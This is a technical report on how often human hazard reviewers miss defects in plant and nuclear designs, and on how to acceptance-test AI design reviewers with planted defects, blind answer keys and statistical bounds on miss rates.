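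The estimated miss rate depends heavily on such decisions. If the second auditor had accepted 30 matches at the end of the phase instead of 35, the estimated total would have been 55 defects, and each contractor would have found about 74 percent of them. With the same logs, a stricter auditor could easily have produced a final miss rate of about 26 percent instead of 12 to 15 percent.

The auditors also compared the severity grades that the two contractors gave the 35 shared hazards. The contractors gave the same grade to 23 hazards. Their grades differed by one level for seven hazards, by two levels for three, and by three levels for two, which one contractor called negligible and the other catastrophic. Most of the large differences had a reasonable explanation, such as a design that used more toxic materials. Even so, a test that counts only "serious" misses will give different results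 depending on who decides what is serious, so the testers should agree on the grades before anyone sees the reviewers' findings.

### Why the estimated total is usually too small

Capture–recapture assumes that all hazards are equally easy to find. In practice, some are obvious to everyone and others are hard for anyone to find. Both teams find the obvious ones, so their lists overlap heavily, and the formula then underestimates how many hazards remain.

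An invented example shows how large the error can be. Suppose a design has 100 hazards, and two teams each have a 90 percent chance of finding any of the 60 easy ones and a 10 percent chance of finding any of the 40 hard ones. On average, each team finds 54 easy hazards and 4 hard ones, 58 in total. The two lists share an average of 48.6 easy hazards and 0.4 hard ones, 49 in total. The formula gives 58 × 58 / 49, or about 69 hazards, when the design has 100.

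The teams would conclude that each had found about 84 percent of the hazards, when each had actually found 58 percent. Their combined list has 67 entries, so they would expect about two hazards to remain, but 33 would remain. The two defence contractors had an apparent success rate close to 84 percent at the end of their project. The contractors did not necessarily find only 58 percent of the hazards, but their lists could not rule that out.

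The same result can be written in general form. If *p* is the average chance that a team finds a hazard, and *v* is the variance of that chance across hazards, the formula gives on average about

*N* × *p*² / (*p*² + *v*).

The estimate is right only if *v* is zero, meaning that every hazard is equally easy to find. Otherwise it is too low. With two different kinds of team, the covariance between their chances of finding each hazard replaces *v*. If each team tends to find the hazards the other tends to miss, the covariance can be negative, and the estimate is then too high.

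Caseley and colleagues illustrate this danger with a team that finds 30 hazards and another that finds 20, all of them on the first team's list. By the formula, the first team found every hazard. That may be true, or the second team may have done a cursory job and found only the easy ones.

They also argue that the contractors' common standard, similar techniques and similarly qualified staff add to confidence in the comparison. These similarities make it fairer to compare the contractors with each other, but they make the estimated total less reliable, because teams this similar are likely to have trouble with the same hazards.

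Some errors push the estimated miss rate up by making the overlap between the two teams' lists too small. An auditor may fail to recognise that two descriptions refer to the same hazard, or a hazard may exist in only one of the two designs, so the other contractor couldn't have found it. These errors mostly disappear when both teams review the same design and somebody matches the lists carefully. The estimated miss rate is then best read as a minimum.

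### How complete a HAZOP is

Both contractors used checklists, past experience and a hazard and operability study, or HAZOP. A HAZOP team goes through the drawings of a plant line by line. At each point it combines a guide word such as "no", "more" or "reverse" with a quantity such as flow or pressure, and asks what could cause that deviation and what would follow. The chemical industry has used HAZOP for decades, so more people have tried to measure how much it misses than have done so for most other kinds of review.

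Caseley and colleagues describe trials on industrial systems in which Suokas used two measures. *Coverage* is the number of hazards a method found divided by the number anyone found in the trial, counting only the kind of hazard the method looks for. *Validity* is the share of hazards recorded in accident reports that the method also found. HAZOP scored 89 percent for coverage and 71 percent for validity.

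HAZOP missed 11 percent of hazards when measured against what other analysts found and 29 percent when measured against accidents. This gap matters when choosing a baseline. The 11 percent figure leaves out hazards that no analyst thought of, as well as those outside the method's search pattern, which a plant's owner would still want to know about.

Results also varied between analysts. The measure of agreement between them reached 100 percent in only one of Suokas's three HAZOP studies, and it fell to 50 percent when the comparison included the events and permanent weaknesses that lead to accidents. In one case the most experienced practitioner found the fewest hazards. A single engineer, even a respected one, may therefore be a poor benchmark for an AI reviewer.

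*Risk analysis of a distillation unit* (Taylor, Hansen and colleagues, 1982) follows a single design from its drawings to its first operation. The unit, at the Danish company Grindsted Products, separated methanol from an organic product in batches. Its designers and outside risk analysts did a HAZOP, then an action error analysis. For each step of the operating procedure, they considered what would happen if the operator did it too early, too late, in the wrong direction or not at all. They also did a search based on a list of accident types, and a round of safety checks.

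The analyses and checks based on diagrams identified about 200 significant sources of hazard. When staff tested the finished unit during commissioning, they found about twenty more that nobody could have found on the diagrams. The diagram-based work had therefore found about 90 percent of the total. Taylor and colleagues wrote immediately after commissioning and assumed that no hazards remained, so the true share can only have been the same or lower.

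One problem found during commissioning was serious. A single failure in the controller's output circuits could open the valve at the bottom of the still at any time and possibly release boiling methanol. The team had noticed this during the design work, but somebody recorded the action ambiguously, and nobody analysed the partial fix that reduced the problem. If a miss rate were calculated from the review's findings, this hazard would count as caught.

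The project also showed how much a human baseline depends on the reviewers' tools. An earlier HAZOP of a larger plant, which the company never built, recorded 9 potential disturbances in similar distillation equipment and led to 2 design changes. The later HAZOP used a printed list of possible causes, recorded 19 potential disturbances in the corresponding vessels, and led to 12 design changes. Taylor and colleagues observed that the list helped most towards the end of a long session, when people ran out of patience and imagination. An AI reviewer would therefore look about twice as good compared with the first team as with the second.

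### Parts of the plant's life that nobody reviews

Process Improvement Institute, a consultancy that leads HAZOP studies, had different but equivalent expert teams review the same unit at several sites. Their findings overlapped by 80 percent, and each team missed 5 percent of the major accident scenarios that the other found. The consultancy sells the service it was testing, and its account doesn't give the number of sites or scenarios.

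Each team found about 95 percent of the major scenarios, according to the capture–recapture formula. The teams presumably used the consultancy's own method and may have shared its blind spots, which would make this estimate too high. It is still plausible that good teams do better on major scenarios than on hazards in general, because they give those scenarios more attention.

The consultancy thinks teams miss most accidents because they never review the operating modes in which those accidents happen. It says that 70 to 80 percent of major accidents happen during non-routine operation, such as start-up, shutdown and maintenance, and that more than 80 percent of the HAZOPs it has audited don't cover these modes properly. A team that reviews only normal operation and finds 95 percent of the scenarios there would cover the scenarios behind 19 to 29 percent of major accidents.

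That calculation probably exaggerates the effect. Accidents may be common during start-up partly because nobody reviewed it and added safeguards, in which case start-up's share of accidents would overstate its share of scenarios. But other evidence supports the main point. Rushton, Gowers and colleagues, in *Hazard and Operability Study of Offshore Installations*, surveyed ten offshore operating companies and found that some treated start-up, shutdown and maintenance separately and others did not. The researchers judged some companies' procedures deficient in this respect.

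The HAZOP team for the distillation unit had no operating procedures because nobody had written them yet. It did not consider, for instance, that a valve might stay open from an earlier step of the batch. When the procedures became available, the action error analysis led to 23 changes to the plant. The HAZOP team was competent and careful, but it would have missed most of these problems even with more time to study the drawings.

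An AI reviewer can have the same gap. If it receives the drawings but not the start-up procedure, it will miss nearly all start-up defects, and a test that uses only drawings will not reveal this. Anyone comparing AI and human reviewers should record which documents and operating modes each covered.

Incomplete records can also make the comparison impossible. Some of the companies in the survey by Rushton and colleagues recorded only the items that needed action. Others also recorded hazards that the existing design already handled, and some made an entry for every guide word. If a record lists only the items that needed action, a later investigator can't tell whether the team considered an unlisted scenario and accepted it or never thought of it.

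### Why accident records make reviewers look worse

Park, Pasman and Rogers (2018), in *Does a HAZOP reveal to us all the hazards*, are more pessimistic. They refer to studies that check, after an incident, whether the earlier review had predicted it. They write that such studies commonly find that reviews had identified only half of the important scenarios. This figure and the 85 to 95 percent figure can both be right, though they are hard to reconcile.

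A scenario that reviewers identify usually gets a safeguard, and the safeguard makes an accident less likely. A missed scenario gets nothing. Accidents therefore come disproportionately from the missed ones. Let *d* be the share of scenarios that a review finds, and let *r* be the accident rate of a found scenario relative to a missed one. If the scenarios are otherwise equally likely, the share of accidents that the review had predicted is

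*dr* / (*dr* + 1 − *d*).

If a review finds 85 percent of accident scenarios, and safeguards cut the accident rate for those scenarios to 18 percent of what it would have been, almost exactly half of the remaining accidents will come from scenarios the review missed. A team that missed 15 percent of scenarios would therefore appear from the accident record to have missed 50 percent, and better safeguards would make the team look worse. Accidents at similar plants that the team's review could not have made safer avoid this bias, and they are also a sensible source of test cases for an AI.

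MacGregor's *Results Matter* cites a review of 21 major US accidents between 1998 and 2008, in which 39 people died. Failure to identify a credible scenario during the hazard review contributed to more of these accidents than any other kind of failure.

MacGregor also compared three real HAZOPs in the oil and gas industry with a method he advocates, which follows the flow through the plant and considers the failure of each component in turn. After removing duplicates, the HAZOP for a heavy oil facility listed 58 causes and his method listed 93, while for a gas well the counts were 67 and 119. For a refinery's coking unit, the counts were 688 and 1,470, including duplicates. Overall, the HAZOPs listed about half as many causes as his method.

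Dividing one method's total by another's doesn't give a detection rate, because the two lists may contain different causes. For the coking unit, 1,024 of the rival method's 1,470 causes had no equivalent in the HAZOP, so the HAZOP matched only 446, or 30 percent. The rival method matched 593 of the HAZOP's 688 causes, or 86 percent. The two counts of shared causes, 446 and 593, differ because many entries don't match one to one, so they can't be used directly for a capture–recapture estimate.

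The method also generates causes from templates, such as eight for unloading any truck into a tank, so many of the extra entries may add little. Some clearly mattered, since the HAZOP team for the coking unit considered no pool or jet fires and overlooked ways a heat exchanger could overheat. MacGregor's figures are good evidence that these HAZOP teams missed things, but they don't reliably show how much. Taylor and colleagues define completeness in two ways, as a share of the sources of risk or as a share of the expected loss, and a count of causes measures only the first.

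In the heavy oil study, the HAZOP team listed 23 causes against 24 in the first section of the plant and only 2 against 10 in the last. MacGregor suggests that the team was tired or running out of time. But at the gas well, the HAZOP did better at the end than at the beginning, so these two studies don't show whether fatigue was responsible.

### Design errors found after nuclear plants start up

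The best records of escaped defects come from nuclear plants, because US law requires their owners to report conditions outside the design basis. The design basis is the set of conditions and limits that the plant's safety case assumes. The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Causes and Significance of Design-Basis Issues at U.S. Nuclear Power Plants* counted more than 3,100 reports with design-basis issues between 1985 and 1997, or about 240 a year. There were 563 in 1997, an average of about five for each of 110 plants, and 41 of them came from the Cook plant's two units.

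Design errors dating back to the original licensing contributed to 70 percent of the 1997 issues. These errors had survived the designer's checks, the licensing review and, in many cases, more than twenty years of operation. Only a small fraction of the issues were potentially significant for risk, so the count doesn't mean that each plant had five serious hazards.

The number of reported errors also doesn't give a miss rate, because nobody knows how many errors the original reviewers caught or how many remain. It also depends on how hard people look. The count rose from 194 in 1995 to 377 in 1996 and 563 in 1997, as the regulator surveyed plant owners about their design bases and sent inspection teams with a strong interest in design. The old designs had not become worse. If plant owners now run AI reviewers over their old design files, the count will probably rise again, and the increase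 will reflect the extra searching as much as the condition of the plants.

Later reviews catch some defects that earlier ones missed. Stručić (2017), in *Summary report of events related to design deficiency*, selected 774 event reports from international, US, French and German databases for detailed study. A review process had detected more than half of the US cases, though each of these errors had already passed at least one earlier chance of detection.

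*Design errors in nuclear power plant* (Taylor, 1974) classifies 37 design errors from reports of reactor incidents. Twenty-one of them (57 percent) were found during operation, 11 during maintenance or related tests, and only 5 during commissioning. Taylor points out that people may correct errors found during construction without reporting them, so the 57 percent is a share of reported errors, and we can infer little from it about how many errors the checkers had caught.

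Taylor attributed 12 errors to oversight, 10 to calculation or sizing, 9 to complex interactions and 6 to phenomena unknown at the time, counting some errors twice. Nine of the ten calculation errors were serious. The classification was subjective and the sample small, but the results suggest that many of the defects that reviewers missed were ordinary mistakes that a second calculation could have exposed, and an AI reviewer may help most with these.

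Taylor also asserts that checking a design is less reliable than producing it, because people who see very few errors in a document come to accept all of it. He gives no measurements to support this. If he is right, human reviewers will do worst on documents with few defects, and testing them on a document with an error on every page will overstate their reliability.

### Which figures can be compared with an AI's

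Some of the reviews in the table were trials that researchers or consultants arranged on real systems, and the rest come from field data on ordinary projects and plants. None took place in a laboratory where somebody knew every defect in advance.

| Field and setting | What people reviewed | How anyone measured the misses | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defence equipment, field | Hazards of two competing designs, at the midpoint | Capture–recapture (Caseley and colleagues) | 45–52% with enhancements, 33–51% without |
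| Defence equipment, field | The same designs at the end of the phase | Capture–recapture | 12–15% |
| Industrial systems, trial | Hazards within HAZOP's search pattern | Comparison with all hazards found (Suokas) | 11% |
| Industrial systems, trial | Hazards that appear in accident reports | Comparison with those reports (Suokas) | 29% |
| Chemical plant, trial during a real project | One distillation unit, using several methods | Hazards found in commissioning (Taylor and colleagues) | About 10% for all desk work |
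| Process plants, trial | Major accident scenarios | Comparison with a second team (Process Improvement Institute) | 5% |
| Process plants, field | Scenarios behind actual incidents | Hindsight (Park and colleagues) | Often about 50% |
| Oil and gas, field | Causes of hazards at three facilities | Comparison with a rival method (MacGregor) | No true rate; about half as many causes listed |
| Nuclear plants, field | Original designs and later changes | Reports during operation (U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission) | Unknown; 563 issues reported in 1997 |

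The defence figures and Suokas's coverage figure can be compared fairly with an AI's if the AI does the same job, which is to read a design and list what could go wrong. The tester should give it the same documents, match its entries by the same rules and calculate its score the same way. Comparing an AI's 20 percent miss rate on planted defects with the 50 percent from accident records would be unfair, because hindsight makes the human reviewers look worse but doesn't affect the AI's test.

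These results also come mostly from teams that included experts from several disciplines and worked for days or months. One peer checker with an afternoon would probably miss more. An AI should have to outperform the reviewers it replaces, so the standard is higher for one that replaces a HAZOP team than for one that replaces a peer checker.

The table has no baseline for compliance checks. Listing hazards requires people to imagine events that no document mentions, while a compliance check starts from written rules. People may be much better at compliance checks, or tedium may make them worse. The table also has no baseline for checking software or a building's structural calculations, where the mistakes and the ways of finding them are different again. Taylor estimated in 1974 that an experienced programmer's first version contained two or three errors a page, but that figure doesn't measure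 how many a reader would miss.

An organisation that wants a baseline for these jobs will have to measure its own people. The simplest way is to give the documents with planted defects to both the AI and the staff whose reading it would replace, with the staff having their normal time, checklists and reference material. If the staff get twice their usual time because it is a test, the AI will be compared with a review the organisation doesn't carry out.

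## Testing an AI reviewer on known defects

In an acceptance test, testers give the AI reviewer documents with known defects and count how many it reports. The organisation runs this test before anyone relies on the tool, and the result applies only to the job it has defined in writing. If the job is to list every changed value in an uprate application's containment sections, the test needs sections with changed values, sections without any, and an answer key that the tool's developers haven't seen.

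### Fixing the configuration

The testers first record exactly what they are testing: the model and its version, the instructions, the retrieval settings, the contents of the reference library, and how much the model reasons before answering. Any of these can change the result. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) gave AI models groups of closely related simple questions. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon got every attempt right in 80.5 percent of the groups with high reasoning effort, and in 63.1 percent with low effort.

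It can be hard to identify which version of an AI reviewer was tested. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted errors in psychology papers and gave the papers to several AI models and two commercial reviewing tools. Some of the model names he used refer to whatever version the provider is currently running, and the commercial tools show no version, so he recorded the dates of his runs. A date is not enough for safety work, because nobody can go back and check the old version. The organisation should insist on a fixed version and repeat the test when the model changes.

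The test should also cover the whole system, through to the final report. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) describes a multi-stage reviewing system for an AI conference. One stage identified some planted errors that the final review left out. Anyone who tested that stage alone would have counted those errors as caught.

### Using old defects that the model may already know

Real defects from past projects make good test cases. Testers find them in event reports, correction records and peer checkers' marked-up copies. They restore each document to its state before anyone found the defect. They also remove later material from the reference library, because otherwise the tool may retrieve the report that describes the defect.

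The model may also have seen that report in training, since the NRC publishes many of them. *Domain Specific Benchmarks for Evaluating Multimodal Large Language Models* (Anjum, Arshad and colleagues, 2025) lists a programming test with scores of 95.5 percent on older questions and 83 percent on unseen ones. The unseen questions may have been harder, so memory may not explain the whole gap. Testers can reduce the problem by using defects from private company files and changing the names and numbers in public cases. If the tool does much better on the public cases, it is probably remembering some of them.

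Escaped defects are also an unusual sample, because human reviewers missed all of them. Testing a tool on them shows whether it adds to a human review. A tool that replaces a human reviewer must also catch the ordinary mistakes that person used to catch, and the marked-up copies are the best source of those.

### Planting defects

Few organisations have enough recorded defects, so the testers usually have to plant more. They need wrong values, broken rules and omissions, which are quick to plant. In a leak test package, for example, they can transpose two digits of the limit or delete a valve from the test list. They also need wrong assumptions that the whole design shares, which take more work. They might lower the energy release assumed in the accident analysis, then carry the resulting lower pressure through every document. If they change the pressure in only one document, the tool can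 find the defect by comparing documents, and the test measures whether it can find inconsistencies rather than wrong shared assumptions.

Planted defects are often too easy to find. The models found the errors in Litvak's first set so readily that the results did not show which model was better. He made the test harder partly by deleting text, such as a sentence that explained how the researchers had calculated their main measure. The best system caught 71 of the 100 errors in the final set. Every system missed the same seven errors, all of which were omissions.

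A planted defect may also turn out not to be a defect, in which case a reviewer that rightly ignores it is scored as having missed one. Nguyen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, used a language model to plant errors in scientific papers, then checked 40 of them by hand. They judged 33 to be valid errors, 2 not to be errors and 5 to be ambiguous. They also warn that a model may tend to write the kind of error that other models notice, which would make AI reviewers look better than they are.

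Engineers should therefore write the defects themselves. A second engineer should confirm that each one is real and that a reviewer could find it from the documents supplied. For *CivilCADBench* (2026), a test of how well models understand civil engineering drawings, three experts checked every question against the drawing and revised or removed the ones they disagreed about. Such checking is slow, but a mistake in the answer key affects the results of every tool the organisation tests with it.

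Drawings with planted defects also need to be checked for visible signs of editing. In *AEC-Bench*, Mankodiya, Gallik and colleagues (2026) had experts alter labels and references in real construction drawings, then compared the images before and after each edit. A new label in a slightly different typeface would have shown the AI reviewer where the defect was.

### Clean documents and unexpected findings

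A tool that flags every line will find every defect, so the test also needs documents without planted defects to measure how often the tool raises false alarms. Nobody can be sure a real document is clean, so some apparent false alarms may be genuine defects missing from the answer key.

Apparent false alarms may often be real defects missing from the answer key. *MExAS* (2026) tests AI agents that search for all the documents matching a request. A language model examined 1,000 apparent false alarms from these agents and judged 58.5 percent of them to be errors in the answer key. The judge was an AI and the task was search, so the share may be quite different in design review. An engineer should still look at each unexpected finding before anyone calls it a false alarm. If there are too many to check, the engineer can check a random sample. *GUITAR-Bench* (2026), a test with defects planted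 in software apps, uses a sample of 20 for each AI agent.

The number of findings a tool reports is a poor guide to how many defects it has caught. In *GUITAR-Bench*, Anthropic's Opus model reported 383 findings in a simple set-up and 237 in Claude Code, the company's coding tool, but it found more of the planted defects in Claude Code.

### Hiding the answers and scoring the results

The people who adjust the tool should never see the answer key for the acceptance test. If they learn which defects the tool missed and rewrite its instructions until it finds them, the next score mostly shows how well the instructions fit that test. The organisation needs one set of documents for adjusting the tool, another for the acceptance test, and preferably a third in reserve for later versions. Testers should also remove tracked changes and editing dates from the files.

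Because the same tool can give different results on the same document, the testers run it on each document several times. If engineers will run the tool only once per document in practice, a defect found in three of five runs counts as 0.6 of a catch. Counting it as a full catch would overstate how many defects the engineers can expect the tool to find. A test with 60 defects still has a sample size of 60 after five runs.

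The testers then match the findings to the answer key. Nguyen and colleagues counted an error as found only if the comment quoted the altered passage and explained what was wrong with it. The explanation matters because a comment could quote the line with the leak limit but discuss only the units, missing that the limit is wrong. A language model judged the explanations, and it can make mistakes too. *CivilCADBench* tested its scoring software by feeding it deliberate faults, and testers of a design reviewer could test their own scoring the same way with a few invented findings.

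Testers also need a rule for items that the tool skips. *ARCHER* (Anand, Tan and colleagues, 2026) scores programs that check digital models of buildings, and counts a skipped item as an error. The programs can also answer "manual check", which sends the item to a person. Testers should count these answers separately, even though they are legitimate, because a tool could avoid missing anything by sending every item to a person, which would save no time.

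Finally, the testers calculate a separate miss rate for each grade of severity, using grades that engineers agreed on before the test, because an overall rate can hide a serious problem. For example, a tool that finds 58 minor defects but misses the only two that could cause a release has an overall miss rate of 3 percent.

### What a perfect score proves

Suppose the tool finds all 60 planted defects. Its true miss rate may still be above zero, because a tool that misses a few percent of defects could easily find 60 in a row. If the miss rate is *m* and the results are independent of one another, the chance of finding all *n* defects is (1 − *m*)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper bound is the miss rate at which this chance falls to 5 percent:

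*m* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

For 60 defects the bound is about 4.9 percent. A quick approximation is three divided by the number of defects.

| Defects in the test | Missed | 95% upper bound on the miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0 | 18.1% |
| 60 | 0 | 4.9% |
| 60 | 1 | 7.7% |
| 299 | 0 | Just under 1% |
| 473 | 1 | Just under 1% |

Showing a miss rate below 1 percent therefore takes 299 defects with no misses, or 473 with one miss. Few organisations will have that many good test cases for one job. Those that don't can accept a weaker claim or keep a person reading the material where a miss would matter most.

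The first row matters for any test that mixes kinds of defect. If the 60 defects include 15 omissions and the tool finds all 15, its miss rate for omissions could still be as high as 18 percent.

Even that bound holds only for defects like the ones in the test. Suppose a tool misses 1 percent of wrong values and 60 percent of omissions, about the share that the better detector in Fox's study missed. If the testers plant 60 wrong values and no omissions, the tool has a 55 percent chance of a perfect score, in which case the testers will report an upper bound of 4.9 percent on its miss rate. But if half the defects in a real project are omissions, the tool will miss about 30 percent of all defects.

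The formula also assumes the results are independent. If ten of the planted defects are in a scanned appendix that the search software can't read, the tool will miss all ten for the same reason. Likewise, planting 60 transposed digits is closer to repeating one test than to running 60 different ones. Spreading the defects over many documents, authors and formats makes the assumption more reasonable.

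### When most findings are false

A tool can find nearly all the defects and still report mostly false alarms. In a review with 2,000 checks, 20 of which involve a real defect, a tool that finds 90 percent of the defects and raises a false alarm on 5 percent of the sound items would report 18 real defects and 99 false alarms.

The AI reviewer finds 18 of the 20 defects in a set of 2,000 items. It also flags 5 percent of the 1,980 items without defects, which is 99 false alarms. The engineer therefore receives 117 findings, of which about 15 percent are real. The other two defects are among the 1,883 items that the reviewer did not flag.

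If each finding takes 20 minutes to settle, the list takes 39 hours. That may be a good use of a week, since the engineer would otherwise have 2,000 items to read. But after dismissing a dozen false alarms in a row, people may start to dismiss findings too quickly. Nguyen and colleagues studied a public reviewing website whose users marked 283 of its comments as unhelpful. False alarms were the most common reason, at 38.5 percent.

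An acceptance test can easily hide this problem. With 100 defective items and 100 sound ones, the same tool produces 90 true findings and 5 false alarms, so about 95 percent of its findings are real. That share is lower in the real review because defects are much rarer there. The testers should therefore report the false alarm rate on sound items and use it, along with the number of defects they expect in practice, to estimate how many findings the tool will list. In the example above, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.9 percent for half the findings to be real.

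### How well AI reviewers do so far

The best published result for compliance checking comes from *ARCHER*, which Anand and colleagues developed at Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority. The AI writes a program for each rule, and the program checks the digital model of the building. One rule requires each parking space to be at least 2.4 metres wide and 4.8 metres long. Across ten rules, experts labelled 245 building elements for developing the programs and another 270 for testing them.

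The programs written by OpenAI's GPT-5.5 reached an average agreement of 0.976 with the experts. When four different models wrote the programs without seeing labelled examples, the average was 0.468. Much of the improvement for GPT-5.5 came from letting it run its programs against labelled examples and correct them. A building authority would have to prepare such examples for every rule, and Singapore has thousands of rules.

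The 0.976 also counts missed violations and false alarms the same way, so it is not a miss rate. Anand and colleagues scored the best-performing version of each program, which makes the result somewhat too high if they chose that version by its test score. The approach does have an advantage for testing, since a finished program gives the same answer every time and an engineer can read it.

A program that runs may still check the wrong thing. In *Large Language Model-Driven Code Compliance Checking in Building Information Modeling* (2025), Madireddy, Kim and colleagues used language models to write programs for 12 rules and tried them on a house and an office building. They compared the models by whether the programs ran and how many corrections the programs needed. One rule sets a minimum width of 36 inches for the required exit. The program for this rule measured every door in the house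 and listed nine as non-compliant, including two less than 16 inches wide, which are probably cupboard doors. The program counted as a success by the paper's measures, but most or all of the nine findings look like false alarms.

Results on construction drawings are much weaker. Mankodiya and colleagues, some of whom work for a company that sells drawing software, set 196 tasks for OpenAI and Anthropic models from late 2025 and early 2026. In one group of tasks, the AI had to check whether a label on a drawing described the part that its line pointed to. All four models caught the defect in the two cases where the text alone revealed it. In the ten cases where they had to follow the line on the drawing, they scored 5 percent on average. There were few cases, and each model tried each task only once, but the gap is too large to be due to chance.

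The hardest task was reviewing contractors' submittals, the documents that show what a contractor intends to install. The best score was 23.1 out of 100, and the models reported many defects that weren't there. These results may somewhat understate the models' performance, because professionals also disagree about what to report.

The tests on scientific papers cover a wider range of errors. In the test by Nguyen and colleagues, the best system ran on GPT-5.5 and found 71.6 percent of the planted errors, almost the same share as the best system in Litvak's test, which used the same model. Nguyen's best system found 85.2 percent of errors in experiments and 83.3 percent of false claims, but only 47.3 percent of small mathematical edits, such as a changed sign, subscript or number. These edits most resemble wrong values in a design calculation. The true figure for them may be somewhat higher,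 because some of the planted errors that the hand check found invalid were changed numbers, and because the models ran without extended reasoning.

Reviewer3, a commercial tool included in both tests, found 30 percent of the errors in one and 26.5 percent in the other. It gives only a few comments per paper, so it can't list every error even if it detects them all. This makes it a poor choice for checking calculations, though it may suit an author who wants the main criticisms.

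| What the AI reviewed | Sample | Best result | What it tended to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building models (Anand and colleagues) | 10 rules, 270 elements | 0.976 agreement | Not separated by kind of error |
| Labels on construction drawings (Mankodiya and colleagues) | 14 drawings, 4 models | 100% from text, 5% from the drawing (averages) | What a line points to |
| Contractors' submittals (Mankodiya and colleagues) | 36 tasks | 23.1 out of 100 | Judgements about compliance; many false alarms |
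| Psychology papers (Litvak) | 100 errors in 10 papers | 71% | Omissions |
| Papers in eight fields (Nguyen and colleagues) | 24 papers | 71.6% | Small mathematical edits |

Newer models have replaced most of those in the table and would probably score higher. But the kinds of error the older models missed will probably still be useful for choosing test cases.

Some important jobs, such as reviewing structural calculations, seem to have no published test. In *Toward Engineering AGI*, Guo, Li and colleagues (2025) gave models from early 2025 a set of 101 design tasks, 13 of them structural, and no model completed more than 35 percent of the whole set. But those tasks required producing designs, and a model that designs badly might still be good at finding mistakes in someone else's work.

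Another is screening under 10 CFR 50.59, the US rule that determines whether a nuclear plant may make a change without asking the NRC first. A wrong answer is particularly serious because the NRC would not review the change before the plant made it. *The Use of Artificial Intelligence to Interpret Technical Specifications* (Mapes, Al Rashdan and colleagues, 2025), from Idaho National Laboratory, covers two related tasks: answering questions about licensing documents and drafting requests for licence amendments. The most advanced models answered up to 100 percent of questions correctly, but gave wrong answers when the wording changed slightly. On 450 questions taken from one uprate application, none of the less advanced models scored above 60 percent.

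Mapes and colleagues traced the errors to common problems with retrieval, invented answers, and models not checking whether the source text was accurate. A screening tool could fail in the same ways. To measure how often it does, testers would give it a mix of past changes, some of which needed NRC approval, and count how many of those it failed to flag. Hazard studies by language models need a similar test, but none seems to be public.

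### The Idaho case study

A February 2026 case study from the National Reactor Innovation Center at Idaho National Laboratory shows how much an AI tool's configuration can affect a safety document. The center's engineers used a Microsoft tool to write one chapter of a preliminary safety analysis for a hypothetical gas-cooled reactor in a real test facility. The tool worked from design descriptions and engineering calculations.

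The engineers then chose one section, on the plant's major structures, and gave the same prompt to two chatbots. The source document required the containment to leak less than 5,500 cubic centimetres per second at 10 psig. The Microsoft tool, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o from 2024, gave the limit as 10,500, a number that appeared in no source document. ChatGPT, running GPT-5.2, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 both gave 5,500.

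The engineers scored each version from 1 to 5 on four qualities. The Microsoft tool averaged 2.5, ChatGPT 3.3 and Claude 5. ChatGPT got full marks for factual correctness even though it left out the reactor protection system, which shuts the reactor down in an emergency. Everything it wrote may have been correct, so a test needs to score omissions separately.

The retrieval settings also changed what appeared in the text. The engineers varied one setting at a time and measured text in tokens (words or parts of words).

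| Setting | At the low end | At the high end |
|---|---|---|
| Length of each piece of source text | 300 tokens: detail on the reactor building, little on other structures | 2,400 tokens: the reactor building described twice, almost word for word |
| Overlap between pieces | None: later structures dropped out | 360 tokens: the opening repeated near the end |
| Most pieces from one document | One: a generic description | Eight: more detail on subsystems, but also an unfilled "[Facility Name]" |
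| How closely a piece must match the question | 20%: plausible nuclear features with no clear source | 100%: the wind and snow loads missing |

An AI reviewer with the same settings could miss defects for the same reasons. If the strictest matching keeps the wind load from reaching the model, the model can't detect an error in it. These comparisons are only suggestive. The engineers judged the texts by reading them and apparently produced one text for most settings, so some of the differences may be due to chance.

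Nuclear safety analysts also read the whole chapter. It described boric acid control and emergency core cooling, which the design did not rely on. In one place it gave the reactor's power as 600 megawatts, although the facility can only host reactors of up to 20 megawatts. The search software couldn't read images or tables, so some of the parameters the analysts expected were missing from the chapter.

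The case study tested drafting, and nobody planted defects for a reviewer to find. A model that copies a number correctly into its own text may still miss a wrong number in someone else's. The comparison between models covers one section and three models that have since been replaced. The chatbots also handled the source documents differently from the Microsoft tool, so the comparison can't show that their newer models alone made the difference. The leak limit would make a good test case for an AI reviewer. A tester could put 10,500 in a draft, leave 5,500 in the source, and see whether the reviewer reports the mismatch.

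### Consistency and reading drawings

Kelly and colleagues tested 18 models using only questions that are easy for people, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. They wrote 136 groups of four similar questions and asked each model every question six times. On a single try, the top five models were right 96 to 98 percent of the time. They then calculated how often a model would answer all four questions in a group correctly four times each, for 16 correct answers in a row. By this measure, the average for the top five fell to about 86 percent. Claude Opus 5.5, which was not among the top five, fell from 91.2 percent to 63.0 percent.

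If a model were right 97 percent of the time and its errors fell at random, it would get 16 questions in a row right only 61 percent of the time. The top five did better than that because their errors were concentrated on certain questions. Across all 18 models, about half the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong on all six attempts, and the rest came from questions it sometimes got right. Rerunning a tool can help only with the second group, and Litvak found that running the same model three times caught no additional errors.

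The uncertain cases are a reason not to rely on one run in an acceptance test. Suppose the test contains ten critical defects and the tool finds each one 90 percent of the time. A single run has a 35 percent chance of finding all ten. If the supplier runs the test three times and submits the best result, the chance of a perfect score rises to 72 percent. The plant's engineers will then run the tool once on each document, and it will miss one critical defect in ten on average.

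Kelly's results also help explain the trouble with drawings. Misread images accounted for 73 percent of the wrong answers. The models most often misjudged a position, direction or path, or counted objects wrongly. Of 303 counting errors, 173 were near misses, usually off by one. If a drawing shows 43 valves and the test list contains 42, a reviewer that counts one valve too few in the drawing will miss the defect.

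Extra reasoning helps a model work through what it has read, but apparently does much less to correct a misread picture. When Kelly and colleagues reduced Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort, its consistency score fell by 42.4 percentage points on mathematical questions but only 3.1 on visual ones.

These error rates don't carry over directly to engineering drawings. Kelly and colleagues chose questions that at least one earlier model had got wrong, which makes models look worse, and they gave the models no tools for enlarging part of an image. But a piping drawing is far more crowded than a photograph of mugs. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, was consistently right on 90.2 percent of the visual question groups, so Mankodiya's 5 percent is probably out of date for the newest models.

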